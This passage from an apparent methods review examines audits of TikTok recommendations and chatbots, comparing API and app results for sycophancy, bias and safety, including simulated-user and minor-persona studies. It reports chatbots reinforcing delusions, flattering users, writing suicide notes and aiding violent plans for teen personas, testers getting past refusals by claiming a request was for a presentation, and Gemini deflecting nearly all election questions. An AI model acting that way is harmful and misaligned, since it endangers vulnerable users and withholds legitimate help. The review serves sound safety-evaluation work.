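To check the method, the researchers cloned a cooking account four times and fetched the next 200 videos for the original, the clones and three untrained accounts. The clones received far more cooking videos than the untrained accounts and did not differ significantly from the original. They could still have differed from it by an amount too small for the test to detect. If cooking made up 30% of the feed, two accounts would have to differ by about 12 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the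 99% level the researchers used.

In each run of the main experiment, an account watched every video on its topic among 200 recommendations, and the researchers made four clones of it. For the next 200 videos, two clones skipped everything, while the other two watched videos on the topic and marked them "Not Interested". For a final 200, one clone from each pair went back to watching the topic. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if it then received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin, which kept signalling disinterest. They ran the experiment five times for each topic:

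| Topic | "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

To compare the two signals within a run, the researchers pooled 400 videos from two accounts and treated the videos as independent. If clones varied as much as Baumann and colleagues' gaming bots, the true standard errors would be almost twice as large. Clones probably vary less because they share a history, but the repeated result across runs is still better evidence than any single test. Even if one run in five produced a false positive, ten of 15 runs would be very unlikely to favour "Not Interested" by chance.

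The evidence on relapse is weaker. There were 11 relapses after skipping and five after "Not Interested", and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.07 for that difference.

### Advertising to minors

The European Union's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. Its definition of an advertisement covers only promotions that the platform is paid to show, so it excludes, for example, an influencer's paid endorsement of a lipstick. Solarova and colleagues tested whether TikTok matches both kinds of promotion to minors' interests.

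After the researchers dropped politics, six accounts remained, one minor and one adult for each of three interests. Over ten days in December 2025, TikTok showed these accounts 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising. The researchers separated formal advertisements, which TikTok is paid to show, from promotions by creators and brands. Only 14 of the 237 creator and brand promotions shown to minors carried TikTok's disclosure label.

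Their measure, the profiling effect, is a difference in percentage points. For the minor interested in beauty, 136 of 148 creator and brand promotions (91.9%) were about beauty, compared with 5 of 89 (5.6%) for the other two minors, so the profiling effect was 86.3 points.

| Account | Formal ads matching its interest | Profiling effect | Creator and brand promotions matching its interest | Profiling effect |
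|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 1 of 21 | −23.8 | 136 of 148 | +86.3 |
| Beauty, adult | 2 of 6 | +16.4 | 154 of 240 | +60.5 |
| Fitness, minor | none shown | n/a | 40 of 45 | +83.7 |
| Fitness, adult | 58 of 301 | +10.4 | 214 of 233 | +67.2 |
| Gaming, minor | 3 of 7 | +33.3 | 41 of 44 | +93.2 |
| Gaming, adult | 49 of 208 | +14.4 | 82 of 93 | +87.3 |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban on profiled advertisements but that minors still receive highly personalised promotions. The second conclusion is well supported for these accounts. The researchers treated each promotion as independent, but the result also holds when each of the three minors counts as a single observation. The average effect is then 88 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 76 to 100.

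The evidence of compliance is weaker. The three minors saw only 28 formal advertisements between them, too few to rule out profiling. The only positive effect, for the gaming account, was significant in the researchers' test, but that test is unreliable for such small counts. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.08. The study also used only one account for each combination of age and interest, so it has no noise floor for comparing minors with adults. The adults interested in fitness and gaming saw far more formal advertisements than the minors did, but the adult interested in beauty saw fewer.

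The large effects for creator and brand promotions may come from TikTok's ordinary video recommendations rather than a separate system for targeting promotions. The accounts' activity had led TikTok to recommend beauty, fitness or gaming videos, and a make-up promotion is usually also a beauty video. Comparing how often promotions and ordinary videos matched each account's interest would show whether TikTok personalises promotions more strongly. The distinction matters less for Solarova and colleagues' legal argument, because the minors received promotions matched to their interests either way.

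## Testing a chatbot through its consumer interface

Chatbots look easier to audit than recommender feeds. Their developers sell access to the underlying models through APIs, so a researcher can send thousands of questions from a program without creating false accounts. In *Computer says 'no'*, Lippens (2024) tested ChatGPT for hiring bias this way, using 34,560 pairings of a job advert and a CV. The CVs for each job differed only in the applicant's name. ChatGPT rated each applicant from 1 to 100 in a separate request, so one applicant could not affect the rating of the next. The test took about eight hours in June 2023.

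*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to praise or agree with users too readily. In 96% of those studies, researchers relied mainly on APIs.

A developer API is not a substitute for a research API. The research APIs of TikTok and Instagram have gaps, but they return records of posts that users could see. A developer API generates a new answer under settings that the developer chooses, and that answer may differ from the ones users get in the ChatGPT app.

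### The layers around the model

A person who types a question into ChatGPT is using a product built around a model. The company adds hidden instructions, known as a system prompt. The product may also choose between several models, search the web or filter the answer. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, divide the path from question to answer into nine layers. These matter most to an auditor:

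| Layer | Consumer interface | Developer API |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hidden instructions from the company | None, unless the developer writes one |
| Model routing | May depend on the account, subscription or an experiment | The developer names a model |
| Memory | Saved details, custom instructions and earlier messages | Only what the developer sends |
| Search and other tools | May start automatically | Only if the developer requests them |
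| Sampling and reasoning settings | The company's choice | Partly adjustable |
| Output filters and formatting | Citations, formatting and possibly filters | Raw text |

Sampling settings control how a model picks each word. At a low "temperature" it nearly always picks the most likely word, while a higher temperature produces more varied answers. Reasoning settings control how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

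Companies can change these layers without changing the model. In October 2026, before the US midterm elections, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now draws on voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. An auditor who asked about registration deadlines through the API could be testing a system without that source.

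### The same questions by both routes

Wang and colleagues measured the combined effect of the layers they could not switch off. From 6 March to 24 May 2026, they put identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both their websites and their APIs. They tested seven systems on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with agreed answers. Six of the benchmarks covered general abilities such as school mathematics and common sense, and for these they used a published selection of 858 of the original 28,659 questions. They added 200 questions about social stereotypes, 200 that required expert knowledge and 100 pairs of moral conflicts.

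The moral conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post had a second version written from the other person's side. The score was the share of pairs in which the chatbot did not clear the writer in both versions, since clearing both would mean agreeing with whoever asks.

The researchers created five ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, three Claude Pro accounts and three Google AI Pro accounts, and turned off memory and chat history. They also turned off web search and other tools for ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no such setting, so they began every Gemini question with a request not to search the web. They ran every question five times by each route and started each trial with a fresh browser profile.

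A model update between two tests could look like a difference between the website and the API. To prevent this, the software prepared each question in every browser and API session and, once all the sessions were ready, submitted it everywhere within seconds. It typed questions instead of pasting them because one website turned long pasted text into a file attachment. It then saved the whole page, and the researchers removed the formatting and scored both sets of answers with the same scoring software. One researcher checked 1,280 answers by hand and found that the scoring software had read 98.7% of them correctly.

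All seven systems scored higher through the API:

| System | API accuracy | Interface accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | Agreement gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 85.7% | 83.3% | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 88.9% | 84.3% | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.8% | 76.1% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.7% | 84.1% | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.7% | 87.3% | 2.4 | 0.7 |
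| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 90.4% | 86.1% | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 90.6% | 88.7% | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The average accuracy gap was 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 5.6. The last column shows test-retest agreement, which is how often two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong. It averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the websites. Disagreement between runs is part of a chatbot's noise floor, so an auditor who uses the website needs more repetitions. Most of the extra disagreement on the websites came from the two ChatGPT systems.

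### Where the gaps were largest

The average hides large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | API score | Interface score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral conflicts (AITA) | 79.1% | 67.2% | 11.9 |
| Filling a blank using common sense (WinoGrande) | 93.8% | 88.5% | 5.3 |
| Expert knowledge (AA-Omniscience) | 49.9% | 46.0% | 3.9 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 89.1% | 2.9 |
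| Social stereotypes (BBQ) | 93.3% | 91.1% | 2.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 98.7% | 97.0% | 1.7 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 94.7% | 93.2% | 1.5 |
| Completing everyday scenarios (HellaSwag) | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.9 |
| Science exams (ARC) | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.4 |

The moral conflicts account for nearly two-fifths of the average gap, which would be about 2.4 points without them. They measure sycophancy rather than accuracy in the usual sense, so the gap has less to do with knowledge than with a greater tendency to side with the user on the websites. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap. It avoided siding with both people in 72.6% of pairs through the API but only 44.2% through the website.

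Wang and colleagues found significant gaps between the API and the website in 42 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark after correcting for multiple tests. Some of these gaps favoured the website. For example, GPT 5.3 Instant scored higher through the website than through the API on stereotypes (93.9% against 91.5%) and everyday scenarios (91.3% against 88.3%).

GPT 5.4 Thinking's score for filling in blanks fell from 94% through the API to 75% through the website. This gap varied between the five runs, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. ChatGPT might sometimes have used a weaker model or done less reasoning, but less reasoning alone does not seem to explain the drop, because GPT 5.4 still scored 85.4% on this benchmark through the API with reasoning turned off.

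The ranking of the seven systems also changed. The average correlation between the two routes' rankings was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Some of the change is probably noise, since the systems were only a few points apart on several benchmarks. On expert knowledge, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96.

Wang and colleagues offer weak evidence for their suggestion that switching from the API to the website can lower performance as much as going back a full model version. The 4.5-point difference they give between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 is the average size of the changes, whether up or down. GPT 5.4, tested without reasoning, scored lower than GPT 5.3 on eight of the nine benchmarks, and its overall average was 1.3 points lower.

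### Trying to reproduce the website with API settings

Researchers could keep using the cheaper API method if they could adjust the API's settings to make it behave like the website. Wang and colleagues first tried adding system prompts. For five of the seven systems, they used publicly circulated versions, which may have been incomplete or out of date.

The prompts lowered the API's test-retest agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, making it about as inconsistent as the websites, but they did not close the accuracy gap. Wang and colleagues report that the gap, ignoring direction, averaged 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. Averaging their 45 individual results gives smaller gaps, about 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them. Neither pair of figures shows a meaningful improvement.

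The system prompt brought GPT 5.4 Thinking's API score on moral conflicts close to the website's, but in other cases it moved the API's score further away:

| System and benchmark | API | API with system prompt | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, moral conflicts | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, moral conflicts | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, everyday scenarios | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |

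An auditor who tried only the first combination might have concluded that the system prompt explained the gap.

The researchers then varied the sampling and reasoning settings of four models. Changing the sampling settings never significantly affected accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning did in only one of eight tests. But they ran these tests only on stereotypes and everyday scenarios, where the gaps were small, so the settings might still explain some of the larger gaps on other benchmarks.

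The study's main limitation is that companies do not reveal exactly which model answers a question on the website. Wang and colleagues matched each website to the API model with the closest name and documentation, so some of the gap may come from a different model rather than from the layers around the same one. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to explain the gap or tell a company what to fix, though it matters little to an auditor who wants to know what users receive.

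It is also unclear whether every question started a new chat. Wang and colleagues say in the main text that it did, but in an appendix they say that the 200 stereotype questions shared a session, so later questions were sent with the earlier conversation. When they repeated those questions on two systems without any history, the scores barely changed. This suggests that history had little effect on the stereotype results, but they did not repeat the check on the other benchmarks.

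The results may also differ for ordinary users, because ChatGPT Enterprise is a plan for organisations and most people do not ask exam questions with search and memory turned off. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the exact gaps apply to the spring of 2026.

### The gap does not always run the same way

Klem and Peters compared chatbots' websites with their APIs on four kinds of social sycophancy: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing of a situation and siding with both people in a conflict. They collected 57,000 responses and asked each question three times through the websites. Across all four kinds, ChatGPT was more sycophantic through its website than through its API (81.6% against 63.6%), as were Claude (63.8% against 45.4%) and Gemini (57.4% against 47.1%). DeepSeek was less sycophantic through its website (60.5% against 68.3%). In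 the moral conflicts, it sided with both people in 43.0% of pairs through the website and 82.3% through the API.

Klem and Peters found that the ChatGPT website sided with both people in a moral conflict 24.2 points more often than the API, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it did so 3 points less often, a difference small enough to be chance. Both teams took the conflicts from the same benchmark and tested a ChatGPT model numbered 5.3, but they used different accounts and samples of questions, and neither could verify which model the website was running. Researchers therefore cannot use a correction factor from one study to estimate the website's results from another study's API results.

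A chatbot's API and website can also diverge after initially giving similar answers. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it an average of 74.8 through the API and 71.7 through the website. In February 2026, the website average was only 5.5, and 13 of the 15 answers were a bare zero. Someone who monitored only the API would have missed this drop, because the API average was still 75.0. Scarso and colleagues think the drop was a malfunction rather than a better judgement, partly because one answer gave 40 and then added a 0.

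Other comparisons also found differences between the API and the consumer interface. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which covers newer models such as GPT-6-Luna, found that answers to psychological questionnaires were generally less hostile through the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports differences in long conversations.

### The real chatbot or a copy

Many companies put chatbots in their apps without offering a developer API. To audit such a chatbot, an auditor can either type questions into the real product by hand or build a copy that a program can query. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) sets out how to choose between the two.

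An auditor who has the resources to test the real chatbot has little reason to build a copy. A copy is likely to be accurate only if the auditor knows which language model the chatbot uses, can query that model and has the chatbot's system prompt. The auditor should also find out whether the company has added other safeguards or tools. Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, for example, uses a calculator, so a copy without one would not show how often the real tutor gets sums wrong. Harvey and colleagues recommend comparing every copy's answers with a small sample from the real product.

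They tried both methods on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to find out whether it serves speakers of some English dialects worse than others. They took questions from Amazon's published examples, such as whether a jacket is machine washable, and used software based on linguistic data to rewrite them in five dialects, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made versions without capital letters, without punctuation and with typos. This produced 720 prompts, which they entered by hand in Amazon's mobile app from a new account, clearing the chat history each time. Repeated prompts consistently got the same answer, so they asked each one only once.

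Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the original prompts. Many of the errors occurred because African American and Singaporean English often omit the verb "to be", as in "This jacket machine washable?" When a question about a particular product included the verb, Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases (6%). When the verb was missing, Rufus searched for other products in 25 of 36 cases (69%) instead of answering. Software wrote the dialect prompts, however, so they may not match how speakers of the dialects write to a shopping assistant.

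Harvey and colleagues' copy of Rufus, Amazon's chatbot, used GPT-4o-mini and a system prompt that someone had posted online as Rufus's, which they could not verify. The researchers acknowledge that Rufus was a poor candidate for copying because Amazon says it uses a custom model. They compared how often each version asked for clarification or said it lacked information, which they call unsureness. The copy and the real chatbot agreed on more than 90% of identical prompts.

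That figure is weaker evidence than it seems if unsure answers are rare. Two chatbots that are each unsure on 5% of prompts, independently of each other, would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. Like Rufus, the copy gave lower-quality answers to the dialect prompts, which is stronger evidence that the two behave similarly. But the copy had no access to Amazon's products, so it could not reproduce Rufus's most striking mistake, searching for other jackets when the user had asked about a particular one.

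### Election questions and AI search

In the week before the 2024 UK election, 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for information, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Interface audits are especially useful for election questions because companies often treat these questions differently from others.

*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) describes an audit of how chatbots moderate election questions across languages and interfaces. Gemini answered only 2% of the election prompts and blocked or deflected the rest. ChatGPT answered most of them but made mistakes, such as stating that no EU member state makes voting in European elections compulsory. Auditors should report refusals separately, because an accuracy score based only on answered prompts would hide this difference. Google and OpenAI may have changed their policies since then.

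A refusal may also come from a filter that the API lacks. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) put 100 sensitive statements, some about politics, to Gemini and ChatGPT in October 2025. The websites blocked their automation software, so they entered the statements by hand. One language model used as a judge classified 18% of each website's answers as moderated, compared with 9% for Gemini's API and 13% for ChatGPT's. The direction of the difference is more certain than its size, because the judges often disagreed. For ChatGPT, another language model's judgements about moderation matched the human annotators' only 14% of the time.

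Accuracy is a problem even when chatbots do answer. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. The article also gives a failure rate of 90%, but this is less informative because it counts any problem with accuracy, bias or choice of sources. How well either figure describes voters' experience depends on whether Forum AI used the apps or the APIs.

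Audits can also examine which sources chatbots cite when they search the web, and whether those sources depend on who is asking. This is hard to study on a commercial website, where the search results, the user's saved details and the model's choices can all change at once. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, instead built an open-source system that let him change each part separately. He asked six language models about the 2026 US midterms, keeping the search results fixed and varying only a short note about the user, similar to what a chatbot might remember from earlier conversations.

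Over 3,000 trials, a note that the user preferred a particular publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note that the user was a Republican or distrusted mainstream media shifted citations toward right-leaning sources. The note about distrust also increased citations of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points, although the effect varied considerably between models.

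Because the questions and search results were fixed, the notes must have caused these differences. The experiment cannot show whether ChatGPT or Gemini would save such a note, or how they would use it. To find out, researchers would need sock puppets with memory turned on and different conversation histories, and duplicate accounts to measure the noise. Wang and colleagues' design would miss the effect because they turned memory off to make the website and the API comparable.

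## Simulated users in long chatbot conversations

Most of the chatbot tests described so far scored the answer to a single question. Some harms appear only over a longer exchange, for example when someone describes a strange theory and the chatbot agrees with a little more of it with each reply. To study these harms, a sock puppet has to write a response to each of the chatbot's messages, rather than choose from a short list of actions such as liking or skipping.

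### The user, the chatbot and the grader

A simulated user needs a persona, a goal and a way to produce its next message. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which describes a platform for testing how chatbots affect people, writes the conversation after t turns as

Hₜ = ((u₁, v₁), …, (uₜ, vₜ))

where u is a message from the user and v is the chatbot's reply. The simulated user, usually a language model, reads this history before writing each message. The conversation ends after a fixed number of turns or when the user has nothing more to ask. A grader, either a person or another language model, scores the replies against a list of behaviours.

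*SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical triage chatbots by having simulated patients write to the real products through a WhatsApp number for up to ten turns. In some conversations, the chatbot correctly treated a symptom as an emergency but withdrew its advice after the patient played the symptom down without adding any medical information. A test that stopped at the first answer would have missed this failure.

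Researchers must decide how tightly to control the simulated user. *ImpactBench* gives it "anchors", moves it must make at set turns, and the model playing the user plans each message to reach the next anchor without changing the subject abruptly. Every chatbot then faces similar pressure. Researchers can instead describe a person for the model to play and let the conversation develop. This is closer to ordinary use, but a chatbot that changes the subject early may never face the hardest question.

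Some tools let the simulated user do things that a customer cannot. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) combined psychological vulnerabilities with different intentions to create simulated users for nine chatbots, which it reached through an API. The software could rewind a conversation or write the start of the chatbot's reply. These functions help researchers find failures, but they make it harder to estimate how often customers would encounter those failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main model used to simulate users and also one of the nine chatbots, so some conversations had the same model on both sides.

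### Twenty turns with ChatGPT

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues used the looser design in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of how ChatGPT responds to delusional and conspiratorial thinking. To compare the website with the API, they gave the same 14 opening prompts to GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both, producing 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Five of the prompts suggested mania or psychosis, five raised conspiracy theories, and four were more open-ended, such as a question about whether being shut down feels like anything to the chatbot.

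Kimi K2, an openly available language model, played the user. It was instructed to act as a trusting "seeker" who writes in lowercase and is not very articulate. The model could let the chatbot lead it into delusional thinking but was not supposed to introduce such ideas itself. It also had to keep the conversation going and restart it if it stalled. For the website conversations, research assistants copied each message into ChatGPT by hand and pasted the reply back. They used new paid accounts and ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one conversation could not influence another.

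Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for four negative and four positive behaviours. They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3 and could record several instances in one reply. A reply with two moderate cases of delusion reinforcement and one mild compliment would therefore have a negative score of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The table gives the two assistants' average scores per reply:

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
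|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Escalation | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harmful advice | 1.12 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o's negative score was nearly twice as high through the API as on the website. The difference was 5.3 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 9.2 if the two sets of conversations are treated as independent. GPT-5's score was 0.3 points higher on the website, with an interval of about −1.2 to 1.8, so that difference may be chance. An auditor who used only the API would have concluded that GPT-5 reduced negative behaviour by 85%, whereas the reduction on the website was 69%.

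The results also changed with the length of the conversation. At first, GPT-4o reinforced delusions more strongly through the API than on the website, but after about 15 turns the website's replies had caught up. A five-turn test would have made the website look much safer than it was in longer conversations. On the website, GPT-4o's referrals to outside help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased through most of the conversation. The two models had similar average scores for referrals, but GPT-5's referrals came when the user was deeper into the delusion.

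Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with SpiralBench's mid-August results for the same prompts. SpiralBench had supplied both the prompts and the simulated user. GPT-4o's scores had hardly changed. GPT-5's negative score was about ten times its positive score in August, but by October the positive score was several times the negative one, although the endpoint had the same name. GPT-4o's stability suggests that GPT-5 itself had changed, rather than the simulated user or the grading.

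### When the graders disagree

The two research assistants often disagreed about individual replies. The correlation between their scores was 0.41 for particular behaviours and 0.52 for the total negative and positive scores. Each assistant's scores were closer to GPT-5's than to the other assistant's.

This disagreement affects the scores for separate behaviours more than the main comparisons between models and routes, which came out the same whichever grader Kirgis and colleagues used. When the two assistants miss compliments in different replies, the errors partly cancel out over 280 replies. The correlation was 0.68 for referrals to help, which are easy to recognise, but only 0.09 for harmful advice. One assistant often recorded as delusion reinforcement what the other had called escalation or harmful advice, so the total for negative behaviours is more reliable than the score for each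 one.

Averaging scores does not remove a bias that the graders share. The assistants named the models in their notes, and some expressed surprise at how much better GPT-5 was, so their expectations could have influenced their scores. GPT-5 might also have favoured its own replies. But the assistants and GPT-5 produced the same ranking, and bias would explain that only if both were biased in the same direction.

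The scale can also mislead. GPT-5 scored 0.78 on the website, which Kirgis and colleagues describe as being sycophantic about once per turn. Because every instance counts for at least one point, there were at most 78 instances in 100 replies, and far fewer if many were moderate or strong.

### Whether the simulated user is believable

Kimi K2, which played the user, did not always follow its instructions. It was told not to pretend to do things in the physical world, but in one conversation it reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital, all while typing to ChatGPT. GPT-5 responded positively throughout. A real person might have stopped writing or ignored the advice, so the last turns are weak evidence of how GPT-5 treats people in that situation.

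Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate Kimi K2 against real conversations. The *ImpactBench* researchers had five experts from their own project rate the realism of their simulated users from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written the messages. Such ratings can catch obviously artificial messages, but a simulated user can seem realistic and still be unusually persistent or agreeable. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes comparing simulated users' behaviour with records of real dialogues, preferably recent ones from the same kind of chatbot. It warns that a simulation that does not reflect how people behave can produce invalid conclusions and misrepresent marginalised groups.

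### Accounts that pose as minors

People rather than language models have played the user in the best-known tests of how chatbots treat children. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, opened three free ChatGPT accounts with a stated age of 13. The personas were Bridget, who was depressed and had suicidal thoughts; Sophie, who was fixated on losing weight; and Brad, who wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. For each account, the researchers had 20 prepared prompts and up to two hours with GPT-4o.

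ChatGPT gave a simulated user named Bridget advice on self-harm within two minutes and wrote suicide notes after 72 minutes. It gave a second simulated user, Sophie, a dangerously restrictive diet after 20 minutes. After 40 minutes, it told a third, Brad, how to hide being drunk at school. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and reported, in a story carried by Global News (2025), that ChatGPT typically warned against risky behaviour before giving detailed plans for it.

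The study's headline rate comes from API tests, not from these accounts. CCDH sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times and classified 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) as harmful. The API did not receive the accounts' stated ages, and only one prompt mentions a 13-year-old, though several mention school or parents. The 53% therefore describes how the model answered these prompts, not how ChatGPT treated users it had reason to think were children.

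All 638 harmful responses came from 36 of the 60 prompts, which averaged almost 18 harmful responses out of 20. Repeating a prompt therefore added little information, and the rate depends mostly on which prompts CCDH wrote. Even if the prompts were a random sample of some larger set, the margin of error would be at least 11 percentage points, compared with about 3 if all 1,200 responses were independent.

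The accounts received harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts. CCDH suggests that hidden instructions may make the website more compliant than the API. But on the website, testers could also reword a request after a refusal and ChatGPT could draw on the earlier conversation, either of which could explain the difference.

CCDH later compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and classified 63 of 120 GPT-5 responses and 52 of 120 GPT-4o responses as harmful. According to Futurism, OpenAI replied that the test had used the API instead of the chatbot and did not reflect its early October changes, which included parental controls and automatic routing to safer models. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it does not establish that the website was safer. In Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, GPT-5 did no better on the website.

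The increase from 52 to 63 could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15, even if all the responses were independent). The difference in follow-up prompts is too large to be chance. CCDH's slides, published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), report that GPT-5 offered them 99% of the time, compared with 9% for the older model.

CCDH's *Killer Apps*, produced with CNN and published in March 2026, covered ten chatbots, including the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. In November and December 2025, the testers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, such as school shootings and political assassinations (Engadget, *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*). They used one account in the United States and one in Ireland and collected more than 700 responses (IBTimes UK, *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*).

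Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Snapchat's My AI and Claude refused more than half the time, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. Character.AI also encouraged violence in seven cases. This fits PBS's report that Common Sense, a non-profit that rates media for families, considers ChatGPT a moderate risk for teenagers and safer than chatbots built to play characters or romantic partners.

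Gizmodo called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, but chance alone could hardly explain the difference between Claude and Perplexity. *Fake Friend* has a more serious gap for anyone interested in age, because all three of its accounts were for 13-year-olds. The study therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT would have treated an adult differently. Solarova and colleagues paired minors' and adults' accounts on TikTok, and the same design would work here if both accounts sent the same messages.

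### What memory adds

Real users often return to a chatbot that has stored details about them. Neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues allowed this in their tests.

In an earlier study, *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied back the answers. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same models through APIs with no history. When asked to recommend companies, the API suggested Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in users' accounts, and Patagonia 91% of the time, compared with 37%. For all nine recommendation questions, answers varied more in users' accounts than through the APIs.

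The researchers then tried to reproduce this variety with three kinds of simulated user, giving the model either a random conversation from WildChat (a collection of real chatbot logs), the parts of such logs most relevant to the question, or a short description of a person. The descriptions came closest but tended to produce more variety than real accounts did. A simulated profile can therefore exaggerate personalisation, perhaps because it contains little except the traits that make someone distinctive.

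The websites' hidden instructions and settings, as well as memory, could have caused the difference between the answers from the API and those from the users' accounts. Testing new accounts on the same websites would have separated these effects, but the study did not include any. It did find that adding a history or profile through the API, with nothing else changed, altered the results. For 23% of 514 exam questions, GPT-4o mini with a WildChat history gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten attempts without it.

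Memory may make chatbots more agreeable, which is especially relevant to audits of delusion. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a study chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without context from these conversations, and measured how often the models avoided telling the user they were in the wrong. A memory profile, which condenses the conversations into facts about the user, increased this kind of sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

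Part of the effect may be unrelated to the user. Synthetic conversations unconnected to the participants also increased sycophancy, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An audit of memory therefore needs two control accounts, one with an equally long but irrelevant history and one with no history. Jain and colleagues supplied the profiles themselves, but an auditor of a commercial chatbot would have to check what the chatbot had remembered.

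### Do testers steer the conversation towards harm?

Critics can object that these studies find harm because the testers look for it. In *Fake Friend*, testers who met a refusal claimed the request was for a presentation or for a friend. One of the 60 standard prompts already included the presentation excuse. ChatGPT often ended its answers by suggesting follow-ups, and the testers accepted those they thought could lead to new harmful content. In *Killer Apps*, the testers first showed signs of mental distress and then moved towards targets and weapons, according to The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*. The instructions for Kimi K2 were milder, but they still described someone willing to be led and unable to leave.

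Some findings remain valid despite steering. A company that offers its chatbot to 13-year-olds should expect some of them to reword a question, and one set of suicide notes is enough to show that the safeguards can fail. The signs of distress in *Killer Apps* arguably made the test easier to pass, because they gave the chatbots more reason to refuse. Comparisons between chatbots are also valid if every chatbot faces the same pressure, so the contrast between Claude and Perplexity is more informative than either rate alone.

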